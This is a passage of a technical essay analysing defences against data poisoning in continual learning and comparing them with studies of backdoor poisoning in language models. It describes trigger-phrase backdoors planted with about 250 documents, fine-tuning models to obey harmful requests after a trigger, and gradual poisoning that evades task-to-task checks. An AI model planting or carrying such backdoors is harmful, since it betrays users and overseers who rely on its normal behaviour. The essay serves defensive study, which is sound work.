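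An attacker who poisons only 10% of the tasks leaves much more evidence. In the one-parameter example, an operator who recorded the best value for each task could take the median instead of the mean and get 0. The theorem doesn't cover this method because the update rule has access only to the current data and the previous model. It also doesn't cover replay, which Hu and Duan left out because it is harder to analyse. Their abstract's claim that "no defense succeeds" against frequent attacks of these kinds is therefore easy to read too broadly, although the same sentence also mentions regularisation-based learning.

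Failing to converge can also do little harm. If the attacker poisons 1% of the tasks, the running mean is permanently wrong by 0.01, which may not change any of the detector's decisions.

### Comparing each update with the last

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification, which looks for a sudden difference between consecutive tasks. Rejecting any update that moves the model unusually far can block clean updates instead of poisoned ones, because a clean update can move an already poisoned model further than more poison would. For example, if ten poisoned tasks have moved w to 0.65, with h = 9, another poisoned task would move it by 0.035, while a clean one would move it back by 0.065.

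Their score combines the last two movements so that the effect of earlier tasks cancels out. With a constant h, the general formula reduces in one dimension to

d_t = |(1 + h)(w_t − w_{t−1}) − h (w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})| = |m_t − m_{t−1}|

which is simply the distance between the best values for the two tasks. In the example above, the score is 1 when the clean task follows the poisoned ones. It does not reveal which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the published algorithm discards both and returns to the model from before them. An isolated attack therefore costs the operator one clean update as well.

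(The check on task vectors by Pawlak and colleagues also compares updates, but by the angle between them.)

With this check and the averaging penalty, Hu and Duan prove that the final excess risk is at most proportional to K²/T. The one-dimensional case shows why. Their alarm threshold grows with √T to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole sequence below a fixed level. An attacker can therefore hide K shifts of about that size, which move the running mean by about K√T/T, or K/√T, and squaring this gives K²/T.

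The guarantee is weak over a realistic number of updates. For 100 tasks and a 5% chance of a false alarm, Hu and Duan's formula gives a threshold of about 63 standard deviations of the ordinary noise in the one-parameter case. One hidden attack of that size would shift the running mean by 0.63 standard deviations, while ordinary noise would typically shift it by only 0.1. The threshold is so high because the proof covers noise of almost any shape. If the noise followed a bell curve, a threshold of about five standard deviations would be enough. Hu and Duan also derive a tighter threshold for noise without heavy tails, which allows K to grow with T, as long as K grows more slowly.

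Gradual poisoning is harder for the check to catch. If the attacker moves m by 0.05 with each update, m goes from 0 to 1 in 20 updates while the score never exceeds 0.05. The averaging penalty would still eventually dilute a finite attack like this, but the check would help little. They did not test gradual poisoning in their experiments.

### Noise in every update

Rejecting suspicious tasks doesn't help if the attacker poisons nearly all of them, because almost none would be left to learn from. For frequent, bounded and non-shifted attacks, Hu and Duan instead change the penalty.

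Some directions in parameter space are easier to disturb than others. In linear regression, a feature that hardly varies provides little information about its own weight, so a little label noise can change that weight a lot. The attacker does the most harm by putting the entire budget into the most sensitive direction. The proposed defence assumes this could happen at every task and strengthens the penalty on the most vulnerable directions until they are equally sensitive, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another.

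With the standard averaging penalty, the damage is proportional to M/(Tγ), where γ measures how much information a task provides about the most vulnerable direction. The new penalty replaces γ with an average over all the protected directions, which is larger than γ if the directions differ. The damage falls in proportion to 1/T in both cases, so "faster convergence" means a smaller error after the same number of tasks. Hu and Duan prove this only for the special case where the set of protected directions stays the same. The operator also has to estimate M, because a real attacker won't disclose it.

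### How far the assumptions and experiments reach

The two positive results assume linear regression, independent noise, a single correct model shared by every task, and an attacker who can alter only the labels. Hu and Duan argue that large networks behave approximately like linear models under some conditions, and that many current methods train only a linear layer on top of a fixed, pre-trained network.

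The most important assumption for forgetting is that all tasks share the same correct model. In the running-mean example, each clean task pulls w back towards the right value, so the damage fades. But when a malware detector learns family C, the new samples may contain nothing that corrects its errors on family A. Even many such updates might not restore recall on A, and they could reduce it further. The result that occasional poisoning fades therefore applies to a forgotten class only if later updates include correct examples of it, either through replay or because the old threat is still circulating.

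The experiments share this limitation. Hu and Duan randomly split the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images. Each task mixed the classes, so no new classes arrived over time. On CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear classifier, using 768 numbers that a pre-trained network produced for each image. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

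In the test of infrequent attacks, the attacker poisoned ten of the 100 tasks. The defence raised an alarm if the score reached 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, a rule of thumb rather than the theorem's threshold. It detected all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the defence stayed close to that of an unattacked model, while undefended EWC and the replay method iCaRL learned more slowly.

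These attacks were easy to detect, at least on CIFAR-100, where the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 feature values for every image in a poisoned task. A defender could probably have detected this attack without analyzing the model, by comparing the average features of each batch with those of earlier batches. The attack also falls outside the theorem, which allows changes only to labels.

The test of frequent noise on CIFAR-100 used a budget of M = 2,000 for each task, which would change each feature value by about 0.07 if spread evenly. By the same measure, each of the shifted attacks was 38.4 million, more than 19,000 times as large. Hu and Duan report that their penalty reduced the loss of accuracy and sped up learning under the noise.

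The replay method iCaRL did better than EWC when the attacker poisoned ten tasks, which Hu and Duan attribute to its clean stored examples. When the attacker poisoned every task, iCaRL did significantly worse than the regularisation-based methods. Hu and Duan stored only five images per class on CIFAR-100 and ran iCaRL without a penalty on parameter changes, so they tested only a small buffer on its own. A legitimate new malware family could also cause a peak in the verification score, because the best parameters would have changed. The experiments included no comparable change, so they don't show how many useful updates the check would discard in a class-incremental detector.

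### A fixed number of documents

In the running-mean example, an attacker must poison ten times as many tasks to keep the same bias over a sequence ten times as long. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a similar limit for ordinary training on a fixed dataset. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular test case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a set of N. With n = 100, that is about 100 examples in 10,000, or 10,000 in a million. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this limit can be too pessimistic when the attacker can only add data and wants to lower overall accuracy.

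In language models, by contrast, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor seems to stay nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They inserted documents in which a trigger phrase came before random text, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, when each had the standard amount of data for its size.

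They found much the same when fine-tuning existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. According to the curve they fitted for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, this hundredfold increase would require only three or four more. (They caution that other formulas could fit the data equally well.)

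This is consistent with the conjecture, which proposes a limit on how much poisoning the best possible defence could tolerate. Far fewer poisoned examples can defeat training that has no defence.

The running-mean example suggests why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor. If we add a second parameter that affects the loss only when an example contains the trigger, clean tasks don't change it, so its value depends only on the poisoned tasks, however many clean ones there are. Real networks don't separate their parameters so neatly, and clean training did gradually weaken the backdoors. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

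*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) explains the mechanism in more detail with a mathematical model of a single neuron. If the neuron can't learn new features, cutting the poisoned share of the training data by a factor of 10,000 means the trigger must be 100 times as strong to work equally well. The trigger only needs to be ten times as strong when the neuron can learn new features, because the neuron then develops its own detector for the trigger. The poisoning doesn't affect accuracy on clean data.

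The number 250 is also specific to one experiment. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in how a language model uses software tools, and none took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, they needed 20 to 90 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate, depending on the learning rate. In its account of the work, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors and leaves open whether it holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

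### Why 250 documents is not a dose for forgetting

The language-model attack succeeds only if the model behaves normally without the trigger, so it is designed to avoid forgetting. Its results therefore don't show that 250 poisoned files could make a malware detector forget a family.

Souly and colleagues compared a clean model with a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on about 5,000 poisoned passages, 20 times the number in their headline result. Their accuracy on eight standard tests differed by at most one percentage point. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples lowered accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, while fine-tuning with 100 of the 1,000 examples poisoned lowered it to 75%. Part of the drop occurred because the models stopped answering in the required format. The fine-tuning data caused the loss in both cases, and the backdoor did not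 make it worse.

Clean data also do little to contradict a backdoor, whereas correctly labelled samples of family A counteract mislabelled ones. If an update includes 250 mislabelled samples of A and no correct ones, all its evidence about A is false. If replay adds 250 correct samples, half of the evidence is false, and if it adds 25,000, about 1% is. The number of poisoned files is the same in all three cases, so an operator can't judge the threat to A from that number alone.
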